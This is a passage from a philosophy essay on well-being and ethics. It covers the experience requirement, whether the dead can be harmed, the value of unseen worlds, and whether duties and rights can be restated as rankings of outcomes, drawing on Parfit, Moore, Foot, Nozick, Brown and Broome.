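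The standard counterexample to the experience requirement comes from Thomas Nagel and resembles Nozick's deceived man. Nagel describes a man whose friends betray and despise him behind his back, but who never suffers from it. The requirement implies that this is no misfortune for him. Most people find that hard to accept, for much the same reason that they resist the experience machine.

But Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why critics of the requirement have to be careful. In his example, you meet a stranger on a train whose disease seems fatal. You are moved and strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again, and much later the stranger recovers without your knowing. If your life goes better whenever one of your desires is fulfilled, then the stranger's recovery makes your life go better, which hardly anyone believes.

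The experience requirement would explain why the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit you. Parfit considered another explanation, that only desires about your own life count, and your wish was about the stranger's. The two explanations disagree about Nagel's man, who wants his own friends to be loyal. That desire is clearly about his own life, so Parfit's explanation would count it even if the friends' disloyalty never affected his experience.

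We can try to decide between them by changing the story so that you hear about the recovery on the radio. The news pleases you, and the pleasure is good for you. But it still seems odd to say that the recovery itself benefits you, on top of the pleasure. So your ignorance probably wasn't why the recovery did you no good in the original story. This favours Parfit's restriction, although it is hard to say exactly which desires are about one's own life. For example, a nurse who spent months treating the stranger might reasonably count the recovery as a success in her own life.

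Willem van der Deijl, in *The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare* (2021), supports the requirement without relying on such cases. He starts from the idea that only sentient beings have welfare. A company has aims and sometimes achieves them, but nothing is good or bad for the company itself, as things are for its employees. If achieving an aim could benefit a person without affecting her experience, it would be hard to say why it couldn't benefit a company too.

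In *The Experience Requirement on Well-Being* (2021), Eden Lin treats an argument of this kind as the most promising one, but he thinks other theories can explain why only sentient beings have a welfare. For example, a theory might say that a friendship benefits you only if you enjoy it, and benefits you more if your friend really likes you. On this theory, a company has no welfare because it enjoys nothing, but your friend's real feelings can still make your life better or worse without your knowing. Lin's reply seems sufficient, because the theory requires experience for any benefit but lets the size of the benefit depend on things you don't experience.

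### Can anything harm the dead?

Aristotle reported that people think good and evil can befall a dead man, just as they can befall a living man who is unaware of them. His examples are honours, dishonours and the fortunes of the man's children. Heathwood calls the modern version of this the most important argument for posthumous harm. If the betrayal is bad for Nagel's man although he never feels it, then feeling nothing doesn't by itself protect the dead from harm.

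But the dead are also protected from harm because they no longer exist (Heathwood assumes that there is no afterlife). Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it has come we don't exist. The same seems to apply to everything that happens after death, such as damp getting into the diaries, since the brother no longer exists to be harmed.

George Pitcher answered this question in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984). According to Hauskeller's *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017), Pitcher holds that the victim of a misfortune after death is the person who was once alive. The philosopher George Berkeley had a son, William, who died at fourteen. Suppose William had a genetic condition that was always going to kill him young, and Berkeley had died first without learning of it. Pitcher thinks Berkeley would still have had the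 misfortune, during his life, of having a son who was going to die young.

On this view, a later event makes it true that the person was harmed all along, but it doesn't cause the harm backwards in time. Pitcher compares this to the world ending under Ronald Reagan's successor, which would make it true, even during Reagan's term, that he was the penultimate president.

Hauskeller objects that if this were already true, no third president would be possible, so the future would be fixed. But an event that will happen may not have to happen. If Ana is going to burn the right box next week, it can be true today that she will, even though she could still pick the wrong one. Someone who thinks statements about the future aren't true yet can wait until the diaries have rotted, and then say that Ana's brother was a man whose last request would fail.

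Hauskeller also points out that on Pitcher's view a life is never complete. Suppose a philosopher's masterpiece burns just after he dies, someone discovers a copy two hundred years later, and after a thousand years everyone has forgotten him again. His life seems to turn from good to bad, then good, then bad. Pitcher could say that it doesn't change, since there is a single fact about how well it went, which depends on everything that ever happens. That is consistent, but it has the drawback that nobody can know how well a person's life has gone while any of their wishes could still fail.

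Pitcher's definition of harm makes his view harder to accept than it needs to be. He says that something harms a person when it is contrary to one or more of that person's important desires or interests. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* applies this to a Mrs White, whose business was the centre of her life and fails after her death, and calls the definition "false and useless". It is certainly too broad, because it implies that if you wanted badly enough for the stranger on the train to recover, the stranger's death would harm you. Parfit's restriction would help here, and it would still leave Ana's brother with a fairly good claim, since he was asking about his own private diaries.

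Hauskeller himself thinks we can wrong the dead but can't harm them. Wronging someone is like remembering them, which we can do even if they no longer exist, whereas harming someone is like kicking them, which requires them to exist. If he is right, claim 1 could still be true, because breaking Ana's promise would wrong her brother without making his life worse. But the experience claim still faces a problem if it is *bad* that someone has wronged him. Hauskeller could reply that the wrong concerns only what Ana must do, which raises the separate question of whether a promise binds independently of any outcome.

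Some philosophers argue in the opposite direction, concluding that the experience requirement must be true because they find posthumous harm incredible. Heathwood lists Ben Bramble among those who defend hedonism in this way. But someone may find posthumous harm incredible only because the dead don't exist, and that is no reason to deny that Nagel's man is unfortunate.

### Two worlds that nobody sees

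To test claim 2, we need two worlds that differ without making anyone's life better or worse. G. E. Moore described such a pair in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), in reply to Sidgwick's remark about scenery. One world is as beautiful as you can imagine, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars. The other is a single heap of filth. No human being has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore thinks it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we ought to produce it if we could do nothing better.

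He concedes that any real choice would have effects on conscious beings that ought to come first. He also grants that the beautiful world would be better still if people were there to enjoy it. His argument requires only that the world's mere existence adds some value.

If we take animals out of both worlds too, claim 2 implies that the worlds are equally good, since neither contains anyone for whom things could go differently. Most readers probably agree with Moore that the beautiful world is better. However, choosing it requires no sacrifice, so this preference has the same "freebie problem" as Rowland's experiment.

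Another difficulty is that Moore fills the ugly world with whatever is most disgusting "to us", and we can hardly imagine the heap without imagining ourselves seeing and smelling it. He could reply that a thing can be disgusting even if nobody is there to be disgusted, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. This may show that the heap is ugly, but it leaves open whether that ugliness makes the world worse if it never bothers anyone.

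Moore himself lost confidence in the example, a change that Lamb (2018) traces in *The Last Man*. *Principia Ethica* already says that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty. By 1912 Moore thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having some experience. But this commits him only to Sidgwick's modest claim, so he could still say that of two equally pleasant worlds, the one with more knowledge is better.

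### The last man

In 1973 Richard Routley gave a similar example in *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?*. The last man to survive the collapse of the world system destroys every living thing he can, and we can suppose he does so painlessly. Routley used the example to challenge the principle that people may do as they wish as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. He thought the last man acts wrongly even though he keeps to this principle.

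In Routley's second version there are many last people, who know that radiation has left them unable to have children. They humanely kill all the wild animals and fish, farm all the arable land, and replace the forests with quarries and plantations. They may do this for the best of reasons, such as meeting their reasonable needs. Lamb criticises J. Baird Callicott's later retelling, in which the last people act out of bitterness, because that motive might explain why their actions are bad.

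To test claim 2, the example must leave out animals, because they have experiences and even a painless death deprives them of later ones. Suppose that only plants and one woman remain on Earth, and that she sets a device to burn down every forest after her death. Whether the device works will make no difference to anyone's experience, so claim 2 implies that it doesn't matter. Yet many people would hope that the device fails.

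As Lamb points out, Routley's original example is about what the last man may do, not about intrinsic value. A defender of claim 2 can therefore agree that setting the device is wrong, perhaps because it shows contempt for living things. But that contempt doesn't explain the hope that the device fails, since whoever sets the device has shown contempt whether or not it works.

Don Mannison objected that the last man example only appeals to intuition. He asked what we could say to people who don't share the intuition, and pointed out that a survey of opinions wouldn't show which response was right. He also held that there are no values in a world without valuers. Stanley Benn accepted a version of the example for works of art. He thought that if everyone were going to die next Christmas Day, those who cared about art would also regret it if some of the greatest works were going to perish too.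 Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition.

Mannison's warning is fair, but it applies equally to Sidgwick, whose cool hour also appeals to intuition. Benn's art lovers, who are alive now, can value a painting that will outlast them, just as an engineer can care about people born after her death. So even if all value depends on valuers, they may not have to exist at the same time as what they value. The intuitions on both sides seem fairly weak for unseen worlds, and it is reasonable to be unsure about claim 2.

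### Temkin's attack on the Slogan

In *Inequality* (1993), Larry Temkin criticises a related principle, which he calls the Slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. People often rely on this principle without stating it, for example in arguments against equality. Suppose a hospital has one indivisible dose of painkiller and two patients in equal pain. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that pouring the dose away would be better in one respect than giving it to one of them. The Slogan implies that it would be better in no respect, since neither patient gains. Temkin accepts the egalitarian's conclusion, but adds that something can be better in one respect and much worse overall.

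He also rejects the Slogan itself, partly because of the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a child a few months later instead, that child would have been somebody else.

Suppose Nadia has to take a medicine for two months, and any child she conceives in that time will have a painful condition for life. If she conceives now, she will have Leo, whose life will have a value of 40 and be well worth living despite the pain. If she waits until she has finished the medicine, she will have a different child, Mia, whose life will have a value of 80. Nobody else will gain or lose.

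Most people think it would be worse to have Leo now than to wait for Mia. But it is hard to say for whom it would be worse. It isn't worse for Leo, who is glad to be alive and would otherwise never exist. If Nadia has Leo, Mia never exists, so she can't be worse off. The Slogan therefore implies that having Leo is in no respect worse.

One could defend the Slogan by saying that never existing is worse for Mia, but this implies that every child whom nobody conceives has suffered a loss. Or one could compare how "Nadia's child" fares in each case, whoever that child is. This gives the right answer but gives up the idea that a worse outcome must have a victim.

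The case is strong evidence against the Slogan, but it is no evidence against the experience claim, because Leo's pain and Mia's comfort are very different experiences. Sidgwick could tell Nadia to wait, since he wanted as much happiness as possible for all sentient beings. Claim 2 doesn't apply to her choice, because it compares only worlds with the same beings in them.

Another of Temkin's examples does bear on claim 2. He imagines wicked people who fare better in the afterlife than saints do. Keep each person's well-being exactly as it is, but suppose that those who fare best had been the saints all along. Someone who believes in desert will say that this world is better, though nobody's life goes any better in it. (This assumes that being good isn't itself a benefit to the person who is good.)

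### Which value systems each answer excludes

The two questions are independent, so there is a value system for each pair of answers.

| Value system | Is Ana's brother worse off if his diaries rot unread? | Is the unseen beautiful world better than the heap? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure is the only good | No | No |
| The only good is the fulfilment of people's desires about their own lives | Yes | No |
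| Pleasure is all that is good for anyone, but natural beauty is also good in itself | No | Yes |
| Fulfilled desires of this kind are good for people, and natural beauty is good in itself | Yes | Yes |

Claim 1 excludes the second and fourth of these. It also excludes views on which knowledge is good for people regardless of how it feels. In Heathwood's example, the actor Christopher Walken dies believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year. If Tarantino loses, Walken's life contained one more false belief, and on some of these views, that makes his life worse. Claim 1 even excludes a form of hedonism, described by Fred Feldman, on which only pleasures are good for us but a pleasure's value depends partly on whether the thing we are pleased about is true.

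Claim 2 excludes the third and fourth systems, and any system that gives weight to desert for its own sake. An egalitarian can accept Claim 2, because a difference in equality requires a difference in how well some lives go. The Slogan also excludes egalitarians. It even excludes utilitarians who aim at the greatest total happiness, because they would tell Nadia to wait.

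## Do duties, rights and virtues have to be about outcomes?

The outcome claim says that all value comes from the value of outcomes. A hedonist, an egalitarian and someone who values mountains that no one sees can all accept it, even though they disagree about what makes one world better than another. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Consequentialism* (2020), consequentialists judge an act by its results, and a rule or an institution by the results of adopting it. Their opponents think consequentialists misunderstand what makes a person good, and what it is to respect a right or care about a friend.

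### A good will that achieves nothing

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant claims that only a good will is good without qualification. Self-control, for example, is usually good, but it makes a criminal more dangerous. Kant then imagines a person of good will who tries as hard as she can but, through bad luck, achieves nothing. He says her will would still shine "like a jewel", and that usefulness would add nothing to its value.

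Suppose a woman rows out in a storm to a sinking boat and finds that everyone has drowned. *Consequentialism* (Vallentyne 2006) describes nearly the opposite case, in which a thief steals a yacht to get rich, and the yacht happens to belong to terrorists who were going to use it to kill thousands of people. If an act is right whenever no alternative has better consequences, the theft may have been permissible, while the rower may have acted wrongly because she risked her life without saving anyone. Kant would say that she has what matters most, a good will, and that the thief lacks it.

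Vallentyne explains that consequentialism is a test of acts, not a procedure people must follow when choosing, so the thief's motive doesn't affect the verdict. A consequentialist can also recommend praising the rower, because praise encourages other rescuers. But this justifies the praise by its usefulness, while people who admire her think she deserves it. McElwee (2019), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, objects to judging everything by outcomes for a similar reason. Some consequentialists extend the test from acts to motives and character traits, and even to climates and eye colours. McElwee thinks this fails because many ethical concepts are about what we have reason to feel. If a rich man offered to feed a hundred families on condition that we admire a coward, we would have a good reason to try, but the coward would be no more admirable.

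The good will that Kant compares to a jewel still aims at results. He describes it as a will that summons every means in its power, not a mere wish. Somebody who stayed by the fire hoping for the best would not have had the rower's good will. The philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) held a similar view of benevolence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she thought that a person who means well but never bothers to learn basic first aid falls short in charity. A virtue can therefore be directed at results without getting its worth from them. This satisfies the aboutness claim, that every value is directed at some way the world could be, but leaves the outcome claim open to doubt.

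### Rights as side constraints

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which also contains the experience machine, gives the standard account of why rights don't fit the outcome claim. One could treat every violation of a right as a bad outcome and try to have as few as possible, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) illustrates the problem with this view using a case in which somebody else will kill two people unless you kill one innocent person. If fewer violations are always better, you should kill the one.

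Nozick thinks rights work as side constraints. You first rule out every option in which you violate somebody's right, then pursue your goals with the options that are left. The constraint applies even to a goal as good as reducing the number of murders.

Nozick saw that, if violating rights is so terrible, it may seem irrational to forbid one violation that would prevent two. He answers that there is no larger social being who gains when one person suffers for the sake of others. There are only separate people, each with one life, and killing one of them for the others' benefit uses him. This explains why the gain to the two doesn't compensate the one, but the two are separate people as well, and their killer will treat them no better. To defend the constraint, Nozick also needs the idea that a right is a claim against each person about what *that person* does. The one can then tell you not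 to kill him, while the two can ask for your help but can't complain that you are killing them, because someone else is.

Foot illustrated this distinction with two rescues. In the first, you are driving to save five people from the tide and can't stop for a single person in danger elsewhere. In the second, the single person is trapped on the narrow road, and you can reach the five only by driving over him. In both cases, if you go on, one person dies and five live. Foot thought you may go on in the first case but must stop in the second, because driving over someone starts a fatal sequence of events, whereas leaving someone in danger elsewhere only allows one to continue. She didn't regard rights as absolute. She thought you may destroy a house to stop a fire from spreading, and that a railwayman may divert a runaway tram towards fewer people because he redirects a danger that already exists.

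A consequentialist can also find differences between the rescues, such as the fear people would feel if drivers ran them over to save others. But most people's judgement stays the same even if we stipulate that nobody will ever hear about the man on the road.

### Is there such a thing as a good state of affairs?

Foot also raised a more radical objection in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985), where she asked why consequentialism is so hard to give up even for people who reject its conclusions. She answered that we keep being drawn to the simple thought that anyone who prefers the worse of two states of affairs must be making a mistake. Someone who refuses to drive over the man to save five others seems to prefer the worse state, in which the five die.

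But Foot doubted that we know what "a better state of affairs" means here. The phrase has a clear use when it concerns benevolence. If you hear that a landslide has hit a road, you hope it has killed one person and not five, and you would call that the better news. In his introduction to an interview with Foot, Alex Voorhoeve says she returns the phrase to this everyday use, where it describes what a benevolent person should want. But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what a benevolent person may aim at. According to Douglas Portmore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentializing*, Foot held that we can understand "the best outcome" only as the outcome a benevolent person would favour among those we could justly bring about.

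Driving over the man is not one of those actions. So there is no further viewpoint from which it would make things better, and refusing to do it is not paradoxical. If the driver stops only because it would be unjust to go on, she does not lack charity either. Foot hoped that people could get used to seeing "simply a blank" where consequentialists see the best state of affairs. She pointed out that the idea of a best state of affairs plays no part in Aristotle's moral philosophy or in John Rawls's account of justice.

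One might object that we do compare states of affairs that came about unjustly. A historian can ask whether a country would have been better off without a war, even though soldiers on both sides did terrible things. If another driver has already run over the trapped man, we can be horrified and still be glad that five people are alive. Foot could say that we are then looking at the past as benevolent spectators. That seems fair, but it means that talk of better states of affairs applies to more than the options justice permits. She can still deny that such comparisons determine what anyone should do.

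James Dreier rejects the haunting thought itself. He finds it quite plausible that a parent may prefer her own children's safety to that of a stranger's children, and that the stranger may prefer the opposite. If so, it can be right to prefer the worse of two states of affairs, even if "worse" has an exact meaning.

### Honouring a value and promoting it

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon gives the example of a man who betrays one friend to make several new ones. We don't conclude that he values friendship very highly. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues more generally that we value people by loving, respecting or admiring them, and that our acts express these attitudes well or badly.

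Suppose Ana runs a weekly supper for lonely people, and more of them would come and make friends if she entertained the room with things her friend Luis has told her in confidence. If friendship were only something to increase, she would have a strong reason to repeat what he said. Most people would think that someone who felt the pull of this reason didn't understand what it is to have a friend.

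Philip Pettit introduced two terms for this disagreement in *Consequentialism*, a chapter of *A Companion to Ethics* (1991). He says people can respond to a value by *honouring* it or by *promoting* it. Those who honour a value exemplify it in their own conduct, even if that leaves less of it in the world, while those who promote it do whatever will produce more of it. A pacifist who honours peace won't fight in a short war that would prevent a long one, whereas someone who promotes peace may enlist.

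Pettit thinks that promoting is the right response to every value. His main argument is that this view is simpler. Everyone agrees that we should promote *some* values. For example, a health minister should improve public health, not just stay healthy herself. So people who think we should honour other values need two kinds of response, and a way to tell which values call for which, while a consequentialist needs only one. Outside ethics, we also ordinarily expect rational people to promote what they value, for instance when they manage their savings.

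Simplicity is an advantage only if the simpler theory fits the cases. Anderson and Scanlon can also partly explain which response suits which value. Health is a condition that people can have more or less of, so it makes sense to increase it, whereas Luis is a person, and the fitting response to him is loyalty. Pettit may still ask why loyalty to Luis should outweigh ten other friendships, and it is hard to answer without just repeating that Luis is Ana's friend.

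Pettit has a better argument about Luis, from a 1986 article he wrote with Geoffrey Brennan. Some goods disappear if people keep calculating whether to preserve them. Luis couldn't confide in Ana if he knew she would give away his secrets whenever she calculated that it would do more good. To have more friendship in the world, we therefore need people who don't make these calculations. This explains much of what friends do. But suppose Ana could betray Luis once, with good results and no chance that he or anyone else would find out. Promoting friendship would then favour the betrayal, even if a person with the best habits would never consider it. Scanlon's example makes that conclusion hard to believe.

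### Three rankings for one promise

Other defenders of the outcome claim accept that Ana should keep Luis's secrets and that the driver should stop, but say that a ranking of outcomes can support these judgments too. Brown quotes Dreier's method, which is to build whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. Amartya Sen developed an early version for rights in the 1980s. Portmore, in Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, describes the general idea as ranking the worlds an agent could bring about and directing her to the highest-ranked one.

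The recipe is easiest to follow with a new version of Ana's promise to burn her brother's diaries unread. Her brother also asked Luis to walk his old dog, and another friend, Petra, to write to his former teacher every month. Both promised, and both are about to give up. Ana knows that he wrote about them with great affection in the last volume. If she reads the passage tonight and tells them about it, they will be moved to keep their word. (A neighbour will happily walk the dog, and the teacher gets plenty of letters, so only the promises are at stake.)

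The simplest ranking counts each broken promise as −1, no matter who breaks it. If Ana burns the diaries unread, Luis and Petra break their promises, and the score is −2. If she reads them, she breaks her promise but Luis and Petra keep theirs, and the score is −1. On this ranking, she should read them. But according to common sense, she may not break her promise to make other people keep theirs, so treating broken promises as bad in themselves is not enough to explain her duty.

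An agent-relative ranking gives each person a separate score, in which that person's own breaches count for more. If *i* is the person,

Vᵢ(w) = −(3 × breaches by *i* in w + breaches by others in w).

For Ana, burning the diaries still scores −2, but reading them now scores −3, so she should burn them. For Luis, burning scores −4, because he will break his promise and Petra will break hers, and reading scores −1. He may reasonably hope that Ana gives in. The same formula ranks the two outcomes in opposite orders for Ana and Luis.

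Now suppose that Ana made all three promises herself. She knows that next month she will stop walking the dog and writing the letters unless she reads the passage tonight. If she burns the diaries, she will break two promises, for a score of −6, whereas reading the passage breaks only one, for −3, so the agent-relative ranking favours reading. Some believers in strict duties think she must still keep tonight's promise. To give that result, the ranking must also depend on time, so that only the breach she would commit *now* counts for three and every other breach, including her own later ones, counts for one.

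| Who would break the later promises? | Ranking | Score if Ana burns the diaries unread | Score if she reads them | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luis and Petra | Neutral | −2 | −1 | Read |
| Luis and Petra | Relative to Ana | −2 | −3 | Burn |
| Ana | Relative to Ana | −6 | −3 | Read |
| Ana | Relative to Ana, tonight | −2 | −3 | Burn |

By next month the time-relative ranking will have reversed. The later breaches will then be the present ones, so burning the diaries will score −6 and having read them would have scored −1. Ana can foresee that she will wish she had given in. This is consistent, since a duty can bind her at one time and not at another. But it is strange if the score is supposed to measure how good the world is, because the two possible histories haven't changed.

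Ana may also have a simpler reason not to read. She could burn the diaries unread and keep the other two promises, but she won't. "Possibilists" hold that she should still burn them, even by the neutral ranking, because that is part of the best course open to her. "Actualists" hold that she should take her future failures as given, and read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a similar disagreement, over an example by Frank Jackson, to show that two people can rank every outcome alike and still disagree about what someone ought to do. The possibilist argument doesn't apply if Ana can no longer prevent the later breaches without reading the diaries. For example, she may have scheduled two emails that reveal secrets she had promised to keep, and the only copy of the password may be in the diaries. It is still disputed whether consequentialists can explain a duty not to read in that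 case, rather than merely assign it a number.

The weight of three is also arbitrary, and it would not stop Ana from reading the passage if doing so could prevent other people from breaking ten promises. For an absolute duty, Dreier suggests comparing a person's own breaches first and considering everything else only to break ties. S. Andrew Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes a version in which a person treats her own lies as infinitely bad, which, taken literally, makes two lies no worse than one.

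Infinite weights also work badly when there is risk. Suppose Ana is looking for the dog's vaccination papers, worth 1 to her, and there is a one in ten chance that the envelope in her hand contains loose pages of the diary. With a weight of 3, the expected loss from opening it is 0.3, and she may go ahead. With an infinite weight, the expected loss is infinite, and it would stay infinite for any envelope with even a tiny chance of containing those pages. Seth Lazar restates his own theory of duties as a ranking so that he can use decision theory when someone doesn't know all the facts. He doesn't need to believe that outcomes are why the duties exist.

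### Matching verdicts and matching reasons

*Deontology for Consequentialists* calls a theory restated in this way a "consequentialist doppelganger". To make one, you ask what the world would look like if you followed some other theory, and then tell yourself to bring that about. The essay compares this to sorting animals. If all and only animals with spines had kidneys, you could pick out the animals with kidneys by looking for spines, but having a kidney would still not be the same as having a spine. Likewise, the agent-relative ranking picks out the act that keeps Ana's promise, but she may still be keeping it because she gave her word.

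Theories can also be restated in terms other than outcomes. Someone can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by claiming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it produces the most happiness. A religious believer can restate either theory by claiming that God wills whatever it requires. If nearly every theory can be restated in terms of respect or God's will, then being able to restate it in terms of outcomes gives us no reason to think that outcomes are what matters. Dreier accepts this. He thinks the restated theory and the original differ no more than 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit do, and that the distinction between consequentialists and their opponents is unimportant.

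Portmore goes further and thinks the ranking explains the duty. He holds that whenever people act intentionally, they aim at some way for the world to go, even if they aim only to run for the sake of running. It is then natural to suppose that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. Ana has a reason to prefer the outcome in which she keeps her promise, because she bears a special responsibility for her own promises and should blame herself more for breaking one than for letting Luis and Petra break theirs.

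E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross thought this was the wrong way round. They said that if a broken promise makes the world worse, that is because breaking promises is wrong. Christopher Howard raises a related objection with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The plausible reason to refuse is the sixth person's value, but a consequentialist has to appeal to your preference not to do the killing yourself, which sounds self-indulgent. Portmore replies that the explanation can have more than one step. The sixth person's value could explain why you ought to prefer not to kill him, and that preference could explain why killing him is wrong.

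He is right that such a chain is possible, but it is hard to see what the middle step adds. If someone asks Ana why she didn't read the diaries, "I promised" is a complete answer. Saying "I ought to prefer a world in which I don't break my promise, because I promised" explains nothing more.

### What Brown's result rules out

Brown asks whether every moral theory can be restated as a form of consequentialism. To make this as easy as he can, he treats an outcome as a whole possible world, including the act, and lets "the good" mean anything, as long as acting rightly always consists in maximising it. He also ignores questions about explanation and looks only at which acts come out right. He requires only that there is *exactly one* complete ranking of worlds, and that an act is right whenever its outcome ranks at least as high as that of every alternative.

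Let A be the set of worlds a person *i* can choose between, and Rᵢ(A) the ones that *i* may choose according to some theory. Brown proves that the theory fits his definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A), so any two people facing the same worlds may choose the same ones.
- *No moral dilemmas*: Rᵢ(A) is never empty, so there is always something the person may do.
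- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, then y is wrong whenever x is available.

Theories with side constraints or special duties to one's family violate agent neutrality. Suppose that in one world Ana breaks a promise and Luis doesn't, and in another Luis breaks one and Ana doesn't. If each of them must avoid breaking promises whatever the other does, Ana has to choose the second world and Luis the first, but no single ranking can rank each world above the other.

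The agent-relative ranking seems to solve this by giving Ana and Luis a score each. Brown considers ranking pairs, such as "this world, for Ana" and "that world, for Luis", in a single list. But Ana only ever has to choose between pairs that contain Ana, so nobody's duties depend on whether "this world, for Ana" ranks above or below "that world, for Luis". Many different lists therefore fit the theory equally well, and there is no reason to call any one of them *the* good.

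This is the least damaging part of Brown's result, because a consequentialist who doesn't mind having a separate ranking for each person can accept it. But accepting it weakens the supposed attraction of consequentialism, the idea that we should make the world as good as possible, since Ana's own ranking doesn't measure how good the world is. Mark Schroeder doubts that we understand "better relative to Ana" apart from the theories that use the phrase. Portmore instead takes her ranking to be about what she ought to prefer, which people at least have opinions about.

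Absolute duties can violate the condition against dilemmas. Suppose Ana had promised her mother that she would read anything her brother left behind, and later promised her brother that she would burn the diaries unread. If breaking a promise is always wrong, whatever she does is wrong. But any ranking of finitely many worlds has at least one at the top, and consequentialism implies that she may choose it. Martin Peterson has suggested a ranking that goes in a circle, so that every option is worse than some other option. With only two options, each would have to be worse than the other, which is hard to make sense of.

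Leaving the options unranked doesn't help either. Brown imagines promising to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and taking her to Salisbury Cathedral. If Stonehenge is neither more impressive than the cathedral, less impressive, nor equally impressive, the visitor has no complaint, because nothing is more impressive than what she saw. Likewise, if neither of Ana's options is better than the other, both are among the best, and she may do either. Brown and Dreier both find moral dilemmas implausible, so neither regards this limit as a loss.

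Dominance is the least obvious condition, and some people who are quite sympathetic to consequentialism break it. Many think that requiring the best result is too demanding, and ask only for one that is good enough. Brown invents a rule of this kind, under which an act is right if it produces at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. Suppose the options produce 100, 80 and 120. The threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. Now replace the 120 with 60. The threshold falls to 80, so the option that produces 80 becomes right, although the 100 is still available. No fixed ranking can match both results, because 80 is wrong and 100 is right in the first case only if 100 ranks above 80, and then 80 can't be right in the second.

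A theory that lets people sacrifice their own interests can fail in the same way. On "self-other utilitarianism", an act is right if it is best for everybody, or best for everybody except the agent. The outcome (1, 0) gives the agent 1 and another person 0. If the options are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the agent may choose either of the first two but not (1, 0). If (1, 1) is removed, (1, 0) becomes permissible, because it has the same total as (0, 1).

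So the outcome claim, in Brown's version, does forbid something. He counts this in its favour, since a theory that excluded nothing would be uninformative. He also suggests that its opponents can deny that there is any such thing as the good, meaning a single thing that everyone ought to maximise. They then needn't say that people should sometimes do less good than they could, which sounds paradoxical. This is close to Foot's blank, though Brown reaches it by a proof and Foot by asking how people use words.

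### Maurice stays at home

Brown's conditions rule anything out only if the same world can appear in different choices, which he admits is a little artificial. If we considered only choices people could really face, the worlds open to Ana might never be open to Luis, and agent neutrality would exclude nothing. Dominance can also exclude nothing if a complete description of a world includes what else the person could have done. "Producing 80 when 120 was possible" and "producing 80 when at most 100 was possible" are then different outcomes, and a ranking can place them differently.

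Any theory without dilemmas can then easily be restated in terms of outcomes. We give a world a score of 1 if the choice that leads to it is right according to the theory, and 0 if it is wrong. Choosing the highest score always agrees with the theory. (Many other scores would also work, so Brown could still deny that any of them is *the* good.) But nobody could use these scores to find out what is right, because we need to know that before we can assign them. If outcomes may be described this finely, requiring all value to come from outcomes rules out very little.

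John Broome discusses the same problem about preferences in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of a man called Maurice. Given a choice between visiting Rome and mountaineering, Maurice prefers Rome, because mountains frighten him. Between staying at home and visiting Rome, he prefers to stay at home, because sightseeing bores him. But between staying at home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay.

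His preferences seem to go in a circle:

home > Rome > mountains > home.

Most decision theorists regard this as irrational, since whatever Maurice picks, there is something he likes better. But he can reply that staying at home is two different outcomes. Let H₁ be staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, and H₂ staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. His preferences then form a line:

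H₁ > Rome > mountains > H₂.

This is a sensible defence of Maurice, but anyone else can use it too. Whenever somebody's preferences go in a circle, we can remove the circle by treating one outcome as different outcomes depending on what the alternative was. Nobody could then break the rule against circular preferences.

Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to mind being a coward, H₁ and H₂ are different and Maurice is consistent. Suppose another man has the same three preferences but says he isn't worried about cowardice and simply likes home less when the alternative is mountains. Unless something about the mountains could justify this, home is a single outcome for him, and his preferences really are circular.

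The limit works only if some preferences are irrational in themselves, even when they are consistent with a person's other preferences. Broome used this against followers of Hume, who think that reason can demand consistency but can't tell us what to want. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends a moderate version of Hume's view. It argues that standard decision theory presupposes that the description of a choice already captures everything relevant to the person choosing, and so does not address whether the description is legitimate. A moderate Humean might add that its legitimacy depends on what Maurice in fact cares about. His preferences would then count as inconsistent if he cared only about the three destinations, but not if he also cared, for no reason, about which alternative he turned down.

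Broome's limit would make the outcome claim substantive again. Alexander's rule about wearing green on Saturdays would no longer qualify just because a green shirt is a fact about the world. Someone would have to show that it is rational to prefer a world with more green in it. But we would also have to decide whether it is rational for Ana to prefer a world in which she keeps a secret promise, if everyone's experience is otherwise the same. People who believe in duties will say yes, and people who think that only happiness matters will say no. They already disagreed about this before outcomes were mentioned, and describing Ana's choice as one between outcomes does not help resolve it.

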